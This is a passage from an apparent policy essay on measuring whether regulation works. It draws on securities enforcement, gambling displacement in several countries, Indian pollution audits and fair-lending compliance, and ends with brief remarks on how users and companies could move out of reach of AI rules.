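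Formal cases are also only part of what a regulator does. In *Watching the Watchdogs*, Gerken, Irlbeck and colleagues used smartphone location data to trace meetings at SEC offices and company headquarters, and found many outside formal proceedings. An evaluator who measured enforcement by counting cases would miss them.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) states that it is established that enforcement affects market outcomes. The European directives and the office closures support that claim, but the correlations with first prosecutions and SEC resources would be weak evidence on their own.

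### How much insider trading is left

Enforcement has not come close to ending insider trading. Patel and Putniņš applied detection-controlled estimation, the method Feinstein used on tax audits, to 21 years of prosecuted American cases and daily data on prices and trading. They estimate that an episode has about a 15 percent chance of being detected and prosecuted, according to Investor Daily's *Only one fifth of US insider trading caught*. At that rate, nearly six episodes go unpunished for each one prosecuted. Like Feinstein's estimates, this one leaves out any kind of violation that nobody ever detects. Patel and Putniņš suggest that regulators use the results to decide where to look.

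### What exposure costs a company

Fines are a small part of what a listed company loses when the public learns of its accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that the SEC and the Department of Justice pursued for falsifying their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Only 231 paid a fine or a civil settlement, and legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. But the companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value when the news came out.

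Part of that fall is a correction rather than a penalty, because false accounts had inflated the share price. Karpoff and colleagues attribute 24.5 percent of the loss to this correction, 8.8 percent to the fines and lawsuits that investors expected, and the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, by which they mean lower sales and worse terms from lenders and suppliers. A company worth $1 billion would lose $380 million, of which about $93 million would come from the correction, $33 million from legal penalties and $253 million from lost reputation.

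The last two amounts are F and R in the condition for breaking a rule, g > p × (F + R) + N. If the chance of detection is one in three, as the Andersen estimate suggests for accounting misconduct, the expected cost of cheating is about $11 million for a manager who considers only legal penalties and about $95 million for one who also considers reputation. This difference helps explain why companies might obey a law with small fines.

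Karpoff and colleagues calculated lost reputation by subtraction, so any error in the other two amounts carries over into it. If investors suspected that a company was hiding further problems, its share price would fall more, and the method would count the extra drop as lost reputation. The SEC also didn't cause the whole loss. Most of its actions came after a conspicuous announcement, so investors would have punished many of these companies anyway. The sample also contains only companies that got caught.

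A company without publicly traded shares has no share price to fall when its misconduct is reported, but its reputation can still suffer. Karpoff told the University of Washington that the largest losses arise when firms that cheat lose customers and pay more for financing, and private companies have customers and lenders too. Their owners may feel the damage more slowly, though, and an evaluator can't measure it from a share price. A regulator that sets low fines because it expects the market to impose the rest of the penalty is relying on an amount that nobody has measured for private companies.

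R also depends on who gets hurt. False accounts cheat the investors and lenders a company relies on for money. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that depend more on implicit contracts, the unwritten promises that make others willing to deal with them. A company whose violation harms people it does no business with may keep all its customers. In that case R is close to zero, and only the legal penalty and the managers' own scruples deter the violation.

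### What carries over to other fields

Anyone evaluating a law, whether or not it governs securities, needs at least two dates: the day the law took effect and the day somebody credibly began to enforce it. A study that uses only the first date will average together years with and without enforcement. The EU's AI Act specifies both dates for makers of general-purpose models, with enforcement starting a year after their duties take effect.

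Market data is also useful because neither the regulator nor the company under suspicion records it, so a change in record-keeping can't be mistaken for a change in conduct. Workers' compensation claims had the same advantage in the California inspection study. Evaluators in other fields would need records that are kept for reasons unrelated to the rule and that reflect the harm. Share prices reflect harm to investors well but harm to anyone else poorly.

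Researchers have much less evidence on AI safety rules than on securities enforcement. Karpoff and colleagues needed 25 years to collect 585 cases, even though the American market had between about 4,800 and 9,000 listed companies, because only about one in 300 faced an enforcement action in a typical year. Christensen and colleagues could detect a 10 percent change because they had ten years of quarterly data for companies in 26 countries, all based on shares that trade every day.

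A rule that covers a handful of companies and concerns rare accidents produces far less data. Suppose those companies have ten serious incidents in an average year, and a rule cuts the average to seven. That effect would be far larger than the one in Europe, but even without the rule, about one year in five would have seven or fewer incidents by chance.

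## What gambling enforcement changed

A gambler who reaches the limit on a licensed website can open an account with an unlicensed one in minutes, whereas an insider who gives up trading on a tip has few other ways to profit from it. Displacement is therefore easier to see in gambling than in securities, and gambling regulators have a standard measure for it.

The channeling rate is the share of gambling that stays with licensed operators. Sweden's gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen (2024), measures it as the share of players' losses (stakes minus winnings) that goes to companies with a Swedish licence, counting only the part of the market open to competition.

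Suppose a country caps deposits at its licensed sites, and players' losses, in millions, change like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sites | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Unlicensed sites | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| Total | 110 | 95 | −15 |
| Channeling rate | 91% | 74% | −17 points |

A regulator that looked only at its own licensees would report a fall of 30. If the cap caused all of these changes, half of that money moved elsewhere, and the net fall is 15.

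Whether the cap reduced harm depends on how harmful losses on unlicensed sites are compared with losses on licensed ones. If a euro lost on an unlicensed site does twice as much harm, total harm is 120 both before the cap (100 + 2 × 10) and after it (70 + 2 × 25). If it does more than twice as much, the cap increased harm.

The channeling rate can also fall when no gamblers move to unlicensed sites. If unlicensed losses had stayed at 10 while licensed losses fell to 70, the rate would have dropped to 88 percent even though the cap would have been a complete success, so an evaluator needs the amounts as well as the rate.

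### The American poker sites

The US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 made it illegal for gambling sites to knowingly accept most forms of payment for unlawful online bets, according to E-Commerce Times. PartyGaming, a poker company listed on the London stock exchange, stopped taking American customers when the law passed. PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker kept taking them, and by 2011 they were the three largest. Poker companies argued that the law never properly defined illegal gambling and didn't cover a game of skill, according to The Seattle Times' *Online poker faces cloudy future* (2011). For more than four years, Americans whose site had left the market could join one that had stayed.

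On April 15, 2011, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges of bank fraud, illegal gambling and money laundering against eleven people, including the founders of the three largest internet poker companies, and seized the sites' domain names (US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies*, 2011). Fox Business' *Feds Go 'All In' Against Online Poker Sites* reports the allegation that the companies had kept operating in the United States largely by deceiving banks. The US Department of Justice then made agreements with PokerStars and Full Tilt that let the sites pay Americans back and keep serving players abroad, but barred them from taking American deposits.

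Worldwide poker traffic fell 22 percent within a week, according to PokerScout, a firm that tracks it. Card Player, a poker magazine, put the loss at about 70 percent of the American market. Some players moved to other networks. Traffic on Merge, a smaller network, rose 77 percent in three weeks, and the Las Vegas Sun reported that two others, Bodog and Cake, also gained players within days.

Merge was small, so its 77 percent rise does not show that most players moved to other sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three indicted companies had 70 of every 100 American players and Merge had 5. The rise would take Merge to about 9, a gain of 4. If Bodog and Cake each gained as many, 58 of the 70 would still be unaccounted for. Some of those 58 may have been temporarily unable to play because their money was stuck. John Pappas, who ran a lobby group for poker players, estimated that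 hundreds of millions of dollars were frozen on the indicted companies' sites.

The later figures show no recovery. Card Player's *Smaller Online Poker Player Pools Show Global Market Slowdown* (2015) reports PokerScout counts of 51,677 cash-game players worldwide in late April 2013 and 41,139 two years later. It attributes the decline to fragmented networks, especially the closed-off American player pool. But these counts start two years after the indictments, cover a world market in which most countries had changed nothing, and omit anyone who switched from poker to online slots.

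### Australia's blocked websites

Australia rewrote its gambling law in 2017 to prohibit both forbidden services, such as online casino games, and betting services without an Australian licence, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) enforces the prohibitions, and since November 2019 it has asked internet providers to block offending websites. The figures below come from ACMA (2022), from ACMA's *FIFA Women's World Cup gambling crackdown results released* (2024) and, for the last row, from the trade outlet Focus Gaming News.

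| | Websites blocked since 2019 | Services withdrawn since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 481 | over 160 |
| April 2024 | over 900 | over 220 |
| Mid-2026 | over 1,700 | over 230 |

About 60 services left Australia in the first of these two periods and about 10 in the second, even though blocking nearly doubled. ACMA (2025) still describes the 220 or so departures as considerable success, which they probably are, since a service that leaves has changed its conduct. But the operators willing to leave seem to have done so already. ACMA told The Straight (*ACMA's offshore headache*) that many of the services it investigates operate from places with minimal, if any, oversight, and that more of them now use cryptocurrency. For such companies, both the chance and the size of a penalty are close to zero.

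Blocking does keep people off particular sites. Traffic to the ten most-used blocked sites had dropped 95 percent by June 2021, according to iGaming Capital's *Australian regulator issues blocking orders against affiliates masquerading as reviewers*. But this figure only tracks visits to those sites, not whether people still gamble. If a casino reopened the next day at a new address and all its customers followed, traffic to the old address would fall by 100 percent.

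ACMA estimated in 2023 that Australians spent about A$1.6 billion on unregulated gambling, around 15 percent of the market. That implies a channeling rate (the share of gambling that goes through regulated operators) of about 85 percent six years after the law changed. To estimate the law's effect, an evaluator would need the same figure for 2017 and some idea of how offshore gambling would have grown since then without the change.

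### Britain's betting machines

American and Australian enforcers were trying to drive out illegal suppliers. Britain put new limits on legal ones. It had much better data because licensed operators must report their income.

The target was the fixed-odds betting terminal, known in British law as a category B2 machine, on which a customer in a betting shop could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds. The first attempt, in April 2015, required anyone staking more than £50 to use a loyalty card or pay at the counter. The number of £100 stakes fell dramatically, which on its own would have suggested success, but the economists David Forrest and Ian McHale found in GambleAware's *FOBT £50 regulation analysis* that the rule was ineffective in reducing harm among the players it affected.

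In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake from £100 to £2. The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) compares the next twelve months with the previous twelve:

| | Change in players' losses | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| B2 machines | −£1.2 billion | −99% |
| B3 machines | +£435 million | +39.5% |
| All gaming machines | −£719 million | −25.6% |
| Online betting, bingo and casino | +£426 million | +8.1% |

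Shops replaced their B2 machines with B3 machines, which offer slot-style games. The UK government's *High stakes*, a 2023 policy paper, reports that the number of cabinets offering B2 games fell from 32,652 to 7 in three years, while the number offering B3 games rose from 121 to 24,339. B3 games have the same £2 maximum stake as the new B2 limit, but they allow a new bet every 2.5 seconds. A customer can therefore stake up to £2,880 an hour on a B3, compared with £18,000 on a B2 before the limit and £360 on the slower B2 after it. Customers who switched were still far less exposed than before, but they could stake eight times as much per hour as on a B2 with the new limit.

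About 36 percent of the money that left B2 machines moved to B3 machines. It is harder to say how much went online. Former B2 players are very unlikely to account for the whole £426 million rise in online gambling, which was growing anyway. Losses on online casino games grew 34 percent between 2015/16 and 2019/20, or about 7.6 percent a year, according to the government's paper. The 8.1 percent rise across all online gambling was only slightly faster, so there was probably no large influx of players from betting shops. If former B2 players had accounted for the whole rise, the stake cut would have reduced gambling losses by only about £293 million, a quarter of the headline figure.

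Forecasts by interested parties were mostly wrong. Just before the cut, The Independent reported that officials expected other parts of the industry to gain £440 million, and suggested that some of it would go to arcades and casinos, which had lobbied for the cut. In the first year, adult arcades took £36 million more and casinos £43 million less. Nearly all the growth in B3 losses took place inside betting shops. According to Zarb-Cousin, who campaigned for the cut, bookmakers had warned that 4,500 shops and 20,000 jobs were at risk (*Bookies' warnings to government exposed as false*). In fact, 639 shops closed, in a sector that had already been shrinking for years. Opponents were right that gamblers would switch to other machines, a prediction recalled in Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2022), a blog critical of the policy. Over a third of the money moved to those machines.

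There is little evidence on harm. In the six months after the cut, the government found a net decrease of 1.9 percent in machine losses above £30 and a net increase of 1.4 percent in smaller ones. That is a modest shift for a rule that eliminated a £1.2 billion product, and the government cautions that shop closures may explain part of it. The pandemic then shut betting shops for long periods, so later years can't be compared cleanly.

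### The credit card ban

In April 2020 Britain banned gambling with credit cards, except for lottery tickets bought in person. Only about 6 percent of online deposits came from credit cards, but a quarter of players who lost more than £5,000 had used them, according to SBC News' *NatCen* (2024).

Operators obeyed the ban on credit card gambling. The Gambling Commission's *Prohibition of gambling on credit cards* (2021) reports no systemic breaches, and a large bank told the regulator that credit card payments to gambling companies had dropped to a very low level. But the ban applies to companies, not gamblers, who can legally get around it. One 52-year-old man told researchers that he now moves money from his credit card to his current account and pays from there, so his method is "exactly the same as it was before the ban."

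It is uncertain how many people switched to other forms of borrowing. The Commission surveyed 131 people who had gambled with credit cards before the ban. Because of the ban, 49 percent said they now gambled with money they had, and 15 percent said they borrowed in some other way. These answers suggest that the ban stopped people from borrowing to gamble far more often than it led them to borrow elsewhere. NatCen's independent *Evaluation of the Credit Card Ban* is less encouraging. It found that people with few or no gambling problems were more likely to report cutting back on credit cards and borrowed money than people with moderate or severe problems. The share of gamblers who had used a credit card to gamble in the past year was 6 percent just before the ban and 8 percent a year later.

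That last comparison deserves little weight. The survey changed its wording in September 2020 in a way that may have prompted people to remember more, and it counted lottery tickets, which the ban allows. The Commission's reassurance on the same point, that everyone who reported still using a credit card directly had also bought lottery tickets, is also weak. The questionnaire in its appendix marks the answer "since April 2020" as applicable only to people who had bought lottery tickets, so its design at least partly produced that finding.

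The first lockdown also began less than three weeks before the ban, and it closed betting shops and changed people's finances. The Commission found no displacement to unlicensed sites, though it concedes that people who seek out such sites are unlikely to report them.

### Dutch and Swedish channeling estimates

The Netherlands provides the most direct test of what stricter limits do to channeling. In October 2024 its regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit (KSA), limited monthly net deposits to €700 for adults and €300 for players aged 18 to 24 (SBC News, 2026). The average player at licensed sites then lost about €120 a month in the second half of 2025, over 25 percent less than a year earlier, according to SBC News' *KSA chair warns of black market activity* (2026).

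The KSA estimates that 91 to 94 percent of Dutch players still use licensed sites, but that only about half of the money goes to them. A few heavy gamblers on unlicensed sites, the people whom deposit limits most need to reach, can produce that gap. If 94 people each lose €50 a month on licensed sites and 6 people each lose €780 elsewhere, licensed sites have 94 percent of the players but only about half of the money.

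The KSA put licensed sites' share of gambling money at 56 percent at the start of 2025 and 53 percent in the second half. Licensed sites' income was almost flat, at €600 million in the first half and €602 million in the second, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*. Together, these figures imply that unlicensed sites' income rose from about €471 million to €534 million. If the figures are right, total Dutch gambling income grew by about 6 percent in the second half of 2025, and almost all of the increase went to unlicensed sites.

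Those numbers are uncertain. SBC News also reports a licensed share of about 49 percent for early 2025, while InterGame, citing the KSA's report from that spring, gives 50, so estimates for roughly the same months differ by more than the reported decline. Speaking for the KSA's board, Seijsener (2026) called the channeling rate roughly unchanged in *Speech Ella Seijsener, namens de RvB, 4 juni 2026*. The gambling tax also rose from 30.5 to 34.2 percent in January 2025 and to 37.8 percent a year later, an increase examined in the Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), written with the finance ministry. A higher tax can lead licensed sites to offer worse odds and smaller bonuses, which would push players away from those sites even without a deposit limit.

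Players may also have moved between licensed sites. Monthly active accounts rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million while licensed income stayed flat, as we would expect if people who reached the limit on one site opened an account on another.

Sweden's channelling rate fell from 86 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2024 and 84 percent in 2025, according to Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026). For the 2024 figure, the regulator surveyed 5,767 gamblers and measured traffic to 2,032 unlicensed sites, according to Focus Gaming News' *Online casino drags down Swedish gambling channelling rate*. The market-data firm Blask says the 2025 figure averages a survey result of 89 percent and a traffic result of 78 percent. The two methods differ by 11 points, so a one-point drop is hard to distinguish from noise.

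Estimates of unlicensed gambling depend as much on which sites are counted as on the method. Betting with virtual items from computer games, known as skin betting, accounted for 35 percent of visits to unlicensed sites in 2025, according to SBC News (2026). The regulator leaves skin betting sites out because many of them also offer trading and news.

Estimates also tend to favor the interests of whoever produces them. Licensed operators can use a high estimate of the illegal market to argue for lower taxes and looser limits. A regulator usually wants to show that its licensing system works, though one that wants more staff or blocking powers has a reason to make the problem look big. The Swedish operator ATG put the channeling rate as low as 73 percent in late 2025, 11 points below the regulator's figure, according to the website AlienWP. The Dutch money figures are more persuasive than either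 Swedish estimate because the KSA published them even though they reflect badly on its own limits.

AlienWP also reports that the most common reason Swedes gave for using unlicensed sites was the national self-exclusion register, which blocks people from every licensed operator once they sign up. If so, some of the Swedes who moved to unlicensed sites had asked to be blocked from gambling. The register may still have kept many others from gambling at all, and they would not appear in a survey of gamblers.

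### Where AI use could move

AI users can move out of a rule's reach, much as gamblers do. Suppose a rule requires developers to refuse requests for help writing malicious software. A company that runs its model on its own servers can enforce this because every request passes through them. But a user can also download an open model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on a private computer. Nobody else sees those requests, and the developer can't recall the copies.

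Suppose the regulated companies answered 100 such requests a month before the rule and none after it, but 40 of those requests moved to downloaded models. The rule stopped 60 requests. If the downloaded models are just as useful to an attacker, harm fell by 60 percent. If they are half as useful, harm fell by 80 percent, because the remaining 40 requests do as much damage as 20 did before. The British gambling machines were a similar case, because much of the money moved to a product that was less dangerous than the old one but still dangerous.

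The use of AI models on people's own laptops would be harder to measure than offshore gambling. Sweden can count visits to unlicensed casinos, but there are no visits to count when someone runs a model on a laptop, and download counts don't show how much a model is used. Surveys would have the same problem as the Gambling Commission's, since people who deliberately get round a rule seldom say so.

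Companies can move, just as users can. Until 2014 Britain licensed only online gambling companies based in the country. It then began to require a licence from any company that served British customers, wherever it was based. The EU's AI Act similarly covers developers elsewhere that put their models on the European market. A developer therefore can't avoid the Act by moving its head office, but it can still decline to sell in Europe, as PartyGaming did in America. Europe's incident count might then fall while the model did the same damage elsewhere.

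If a rule applies only to released models, a developer can also keep a model internal and use it for months to write software or run experiments, and any accident would happen out of public view. California's SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Evaluators might be able to detect it from the time between the end of training and release. If that gap lengthened at regulated companies after a rule took effect, but not at others, internal use might be displacing public use. The companies might also be testing for longer, which most such rules are meant to encourage, and an evaluator could not tell which it was from release dates alone.

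## The objection that regulation is theater

People who call a rule theater think it changed only the paperwork and the public mood. That objection doesn't fit the gamblers who moved to unlicensed sites, because a rule did change their behavior.

Regulation could become theater without anyone being dishonest. A legislature under pressure to act requires companies to write documents, because an official can check that a document exists far more easily than that a product is safe. Companies hire staff to write them, and the staff describe what the company already does or would like to do. The regulator has too few people to check what companies actually do, so it fines a company occasionally. Voters hear that a law has passed and turn to other worries. Nobody then has much reason to find out whether the product became safer.

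Critics with opposite aims argue that regulation is theater. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that industry in the Indian state of Gujarat asked the High Court to scrap yearly pollution audits because the regulator wasn't following up on the reports. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), worries more about undeterred misconduct, though she also objects to the cost of programmes that may not work. Someone who agrees that a rule is theater could ask for its repeal or for a tougher rule. The better choice depends largely on whether redesigning the rule would make it work.

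The objection contains four separate claims, and a rule can be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms produce documents without changing their conduct | Independent measurements show no improvement, whatever the documents say | Independently measured conduct improves more at covered firms than at similar uncovered ones |
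| The rule only writes down what firms already did | Covered firms met the rule before anyone proposed it, and similar uncovered firms keep meeting it | Covered firms change their conduct, or uncovered firms let theirs slip |
| Enforcement is for show | Conduct stays the same when enforcement rises or falls | Other firms improve after a case, or conduct worsens when inspectors leave |
| Public reassurance crowds out stronger measures | Places with a weak rule adopt a strong one later than similar places with no rule | Places with a weak rule adopt a strong one sooner |

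The top two claims both imply that conduct stays the same, but the remedies differ. If a firm's documents hide bad conduct, somebody needs to check them. If the documents accurately describe conduct that was already acceptable, checking won't help, and the rule has to be stricter.

### Documents without conduct

The idea that an organisation's paperwork can drift away from its work comes largely from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt the departments, policies and procedures society expects because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it helps the work. Following those procedures closely would often get in the way of the work, so organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Inspections could expose the gap, so organisations make them ritual, and outsiders such as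 accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to go along with this.

Organisations in the same industry should therefore look alike on paper but differ in practice. But Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling is bad overall. They thought people who commit to a formal structure may also work informally to make things turn out well.

Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, explained why legislation can encourage this kind of theater. According to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. Her book *Working Law* (Edelman 2016) examines how courts defer to symbolic compliance. On this account, a vague law lets firms choose the evidence that judges later use to assess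 them.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power described the rapid growth of checking in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from medical audits to teaching audits, and called the results "rituals of verification". In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power lists among his critics' complaints that he tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the thing to be explained. A collection of hollow audits shows that such audits exist, but not how common they are or what distinguishes them from audits that work.

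Krawiec looked for evidence that firms' internal compliance programmes reduce lawbreaking and found very little. Over 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies reported having an ethics code. When a researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, they overwhelmingly said their company's code had not changed their behaviour, and some had never consulted it. Krawiec found only three large studies of the fuller programmes that federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed a deterrent effect. One covered 485 corporations and the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980. Another found more wilful and repeat workplace-safety violations at companies with more of the recommended features.

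That last result doesn't prove that the programmes were a cover for lawbreaking. A company that inspectors have caught several times has the best reason to set up a compliance programme, which would produce the same correlation. The studies also relied on violations that regulators had found, and a programme that encourages staff to report problems could raise that number while reducing the true number of violations. Krawiec did establish that American law was giving companies credit for programmes that nobody had shown to work.

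### What honest auditors changed in Gujarat

A much better test requires measuring the conduct separately from the documents and changing the rule for only some firms, both of which Duflo and colleagues did.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and files a report with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The board could strip auditors of their certificates for false reports. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all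 the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the board and included all 473 plants they identified as eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
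- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20 percent chance of a repeat reading at each plant becomes a much larger threat to an auditor who invents results for many plants. If the checks are independent, an auditor who does this at ten plants has an 89 percent chance that at least one gets a second visit.

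Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, only 19 percent were in that band and 59 percent were over the limit. If plants had been aiming to finish just under the limit, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the old-system readings were false reports of compliance.

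The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent without replacing the auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still placed 39 percent of dust readings in the band just below the limit, while 14 percent of the repeat readings fell there.

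About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 83% | 68% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the final survey | 57% | 60% |
| Average pollution in the final survey | | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

An official with only the auditors' reports would have concluded that the new system reduced compliance by 15 percentage points. The survey showed that true compliance differed by only three points, which could easily be chance, and that pollution had fallen.

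Compliance stayed flat while pollution fell because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. One standard measure of water pollution, the oxygen that microbes use up in breaking down the waste, averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, and the limit was 30. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations on that measure is about 43 milligrams, which would leave the average plant at about five times the limit. The plants' response also made sense given the penalties, because once the reports were honest, only the worst polluters had much to fear. The board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 percent of its actions against plants just over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of those against plants at over ten times the limit.

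The fall in average pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the improvement, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The new system also didn't increase participation, and roughly three in ten plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year.

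The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, though, which suggests that the pay mattered. The study also had no comparison group of similar plants exempt from the audit requirement, so it doesn't measure what the old system achieved. The old reports were largely made up, but a plant might still have kept its filters running because an auditor was coming.

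So some compliance in Gujarat did exist only on paper, and changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors removed most of it. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, though they say these numbers rest on strong assumptions. The result also depended on a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. If it had never acted on honest reports, the plants would have had no reason to clean up.

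### Enforcement for show

A regulator may bring cases mainly to be seen enforcing the rules. William Laufer (2017), in *A Very Special Milestone*, describes American corporate enforcement as "tease" and "threat" regulation, in which agencies publish principles of good corporate diligence with no evidence behind them, then make periodic threats to save face. He also thinks this led companies to spend more on policing themselves, though higher spending doesn't necessarily mean better conduct.

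Small fines on paper mills led other mills in the same state to cut their violations, so small penalties don't show that enforcement is theater. A better test is to compare what firms do when they expect an inspector with what they do when they don't.

*The Fair Lending Model* (June 2026) offers some of that evidence. American law forbids lenders from discriminating, and for decades they have used statistical models to decide who gets credit, so their compliance departments may be the oldest algorithmic fairness programmes. Emily Black, Miranda Bogen, Logan Koepke and their colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations, for up to an hour each.

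Supervision sets lending apart. The federal agency that polices job discrimination mostly waits for complaints, while financial regulators can routinely send examiners into a lender whether or not they suspect anything. Interviewees said that these examinations influenced their work more than the risk of private lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Another described colleagues using a settlement at a different company to argue for raising their own standards, which is an example of general deterrence.

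Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending unit, but the lenders' practices varied widely, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict. Some firms built thousands of alternative models and chose the fairest among those that predicted almost as well. Others only removed one input at a time and retrained, and one firm often ran no statistical tests on conventional models because it was confident it could justify them.

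Much of the work was what the researchers call defensive documentation. A firm whose model produced worse outcomes for a protected group would prepare a memo for the regulator, listing the model's inputs and performance, any fairer alternatives it had found and its reasons for rejecting them. Executives could overrule the fair-lending staff if they accepted the legal risk. One interviewee said modellers would refuse a fairer model over a change in the sixth decimal place of its accuracy score. Another complained that firms would let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, but would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

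The study credits supervision with creating a minimum level of testing that similar laws without examiners have not reliably produced. It doesn't show that borrowers got fairer loans, because the researchers didn't measure lending. They also interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Compliance staff have reasons to present their work well, and they may overestimate the effect of a rule their jobs depend on.

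A harder test is now possible because, after the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the main supervisors, removed the ban on unjustified disparities from its lending regulation. It had already told its staff to stop bringing cases on statistical evidence alone. If lenders now cut back their testing, examiners were probably the reason they did it. If they keep testing, it may be out of habit or fear of private lawsuits or a future administration.

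### Writing down what firms already do

Some rules, like the whaling quotas, require almost no change in behavior. Critics suspect the same of the safety frameworks that frontier AI developers write for themselves. Defenders of such rules reply that writing down current practice can keep firms from lowering their standards later.

Suppose that 90 of 100 firms already test their products when a law makes testing compulsory, and that 92 test three years later. If competition would otherwise have cut the number to 60, the law accounts for 32 of the 92. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of only two firms, so an evaluator would have to compare these firms with similar ones that the law doesn't cover.

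The lending interviews give this reply some support. Staff described constant pressure from the business side not to give up anything for fairness, and that kind of pressure erodes voluntary practice. One interviewee who had worked in insurance had not seen regular bias testing there and thought insurers would do it only if the law required it.

The reply fails where no such pressure exists, because firms would have kept up the practice anyway. It also fails when a firm may rewrite its own commitments whenever they become inconvenient, since the law then holds the firm only to the current version. And a written practice can discourage improvement. Several lenders kept removing inputs one at a time because regulators had long accepted the method, though interviewees said it no longer worked on complex models. Some firms tested only for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with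 that, although the law protects other groups too.

### Reassurance that crowds out stronger measures

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The worry about laws of this kind is that a weak rule uses up the political pressure that would otherwise have produced a strong one.

The claim that a weak rule blocks a stronger one is the hardest of the four to test, because it concerns laws that nobody passed. Britain tried and failed to restrain betting machines in 2015, then imposed a far tougher limit four years later. The EU banned insider trading in 1989 and adopted a stronger directive in 2003. Both cases count against the idea that a weak rule blocks a strong one for good, but the tougher rules might have come sooner without the weak ones.

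Crowding out is easier to see in the penalties for a single firm. Krawiec points out that in many fields American law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a programme's failure to prevent the offence doesn't by itself prove that it was ineffective.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million from a violation, with a one-in-four chance of detection and a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $12.5 million, so the company complies. Now suppose courts halve the fine for companies with a compliance programme, which costs $1 million. A programme that exists only on paper lowers the expected fine to $6.25 million, so the violation becomes profitable even after paying for the programme. A real programme that doubled the chance of detection would keep the expected fine at $12.5 million.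 Whether the reduction helps or hurts therefore depends on whether courts can tell real programmes from paper ones. Krawiec thinks they often can't, because firms can easily copy the visible features of a good programme.

### Paperwork as evidence

The other main defence of paperwork is that enforcers can use it later. A lender's memo records which fairer models the lender found and why it rejected them, and an examiner could challenge those reasons years afterwards. A firm's false report is also a statement that somebody can disprove. Under this argument, a rule that looks like theater in its early years may still produce the records that make serious enforcement possible.

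Gujarat shows the weakness of relying on audit reports. Its regulator had years of them but treated its review as a formality because it believed they were inaccurate. The reports became useful only when someone independent repeated the measurements. Most employers in New York City post no bias audit at all, which leaves even less to check.

The record also loses its value if nobody with authority reads it. Examinations of lenders are confidential, so outsiders can't easily take over when the federal supervisor steps back. And if Edelman is right about the courts, the documents may help companies that broke the rules, because a judge who accepts a policy as proof of good faith will treat extensive records as a defence.

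## New York City's hiring-algorithm law

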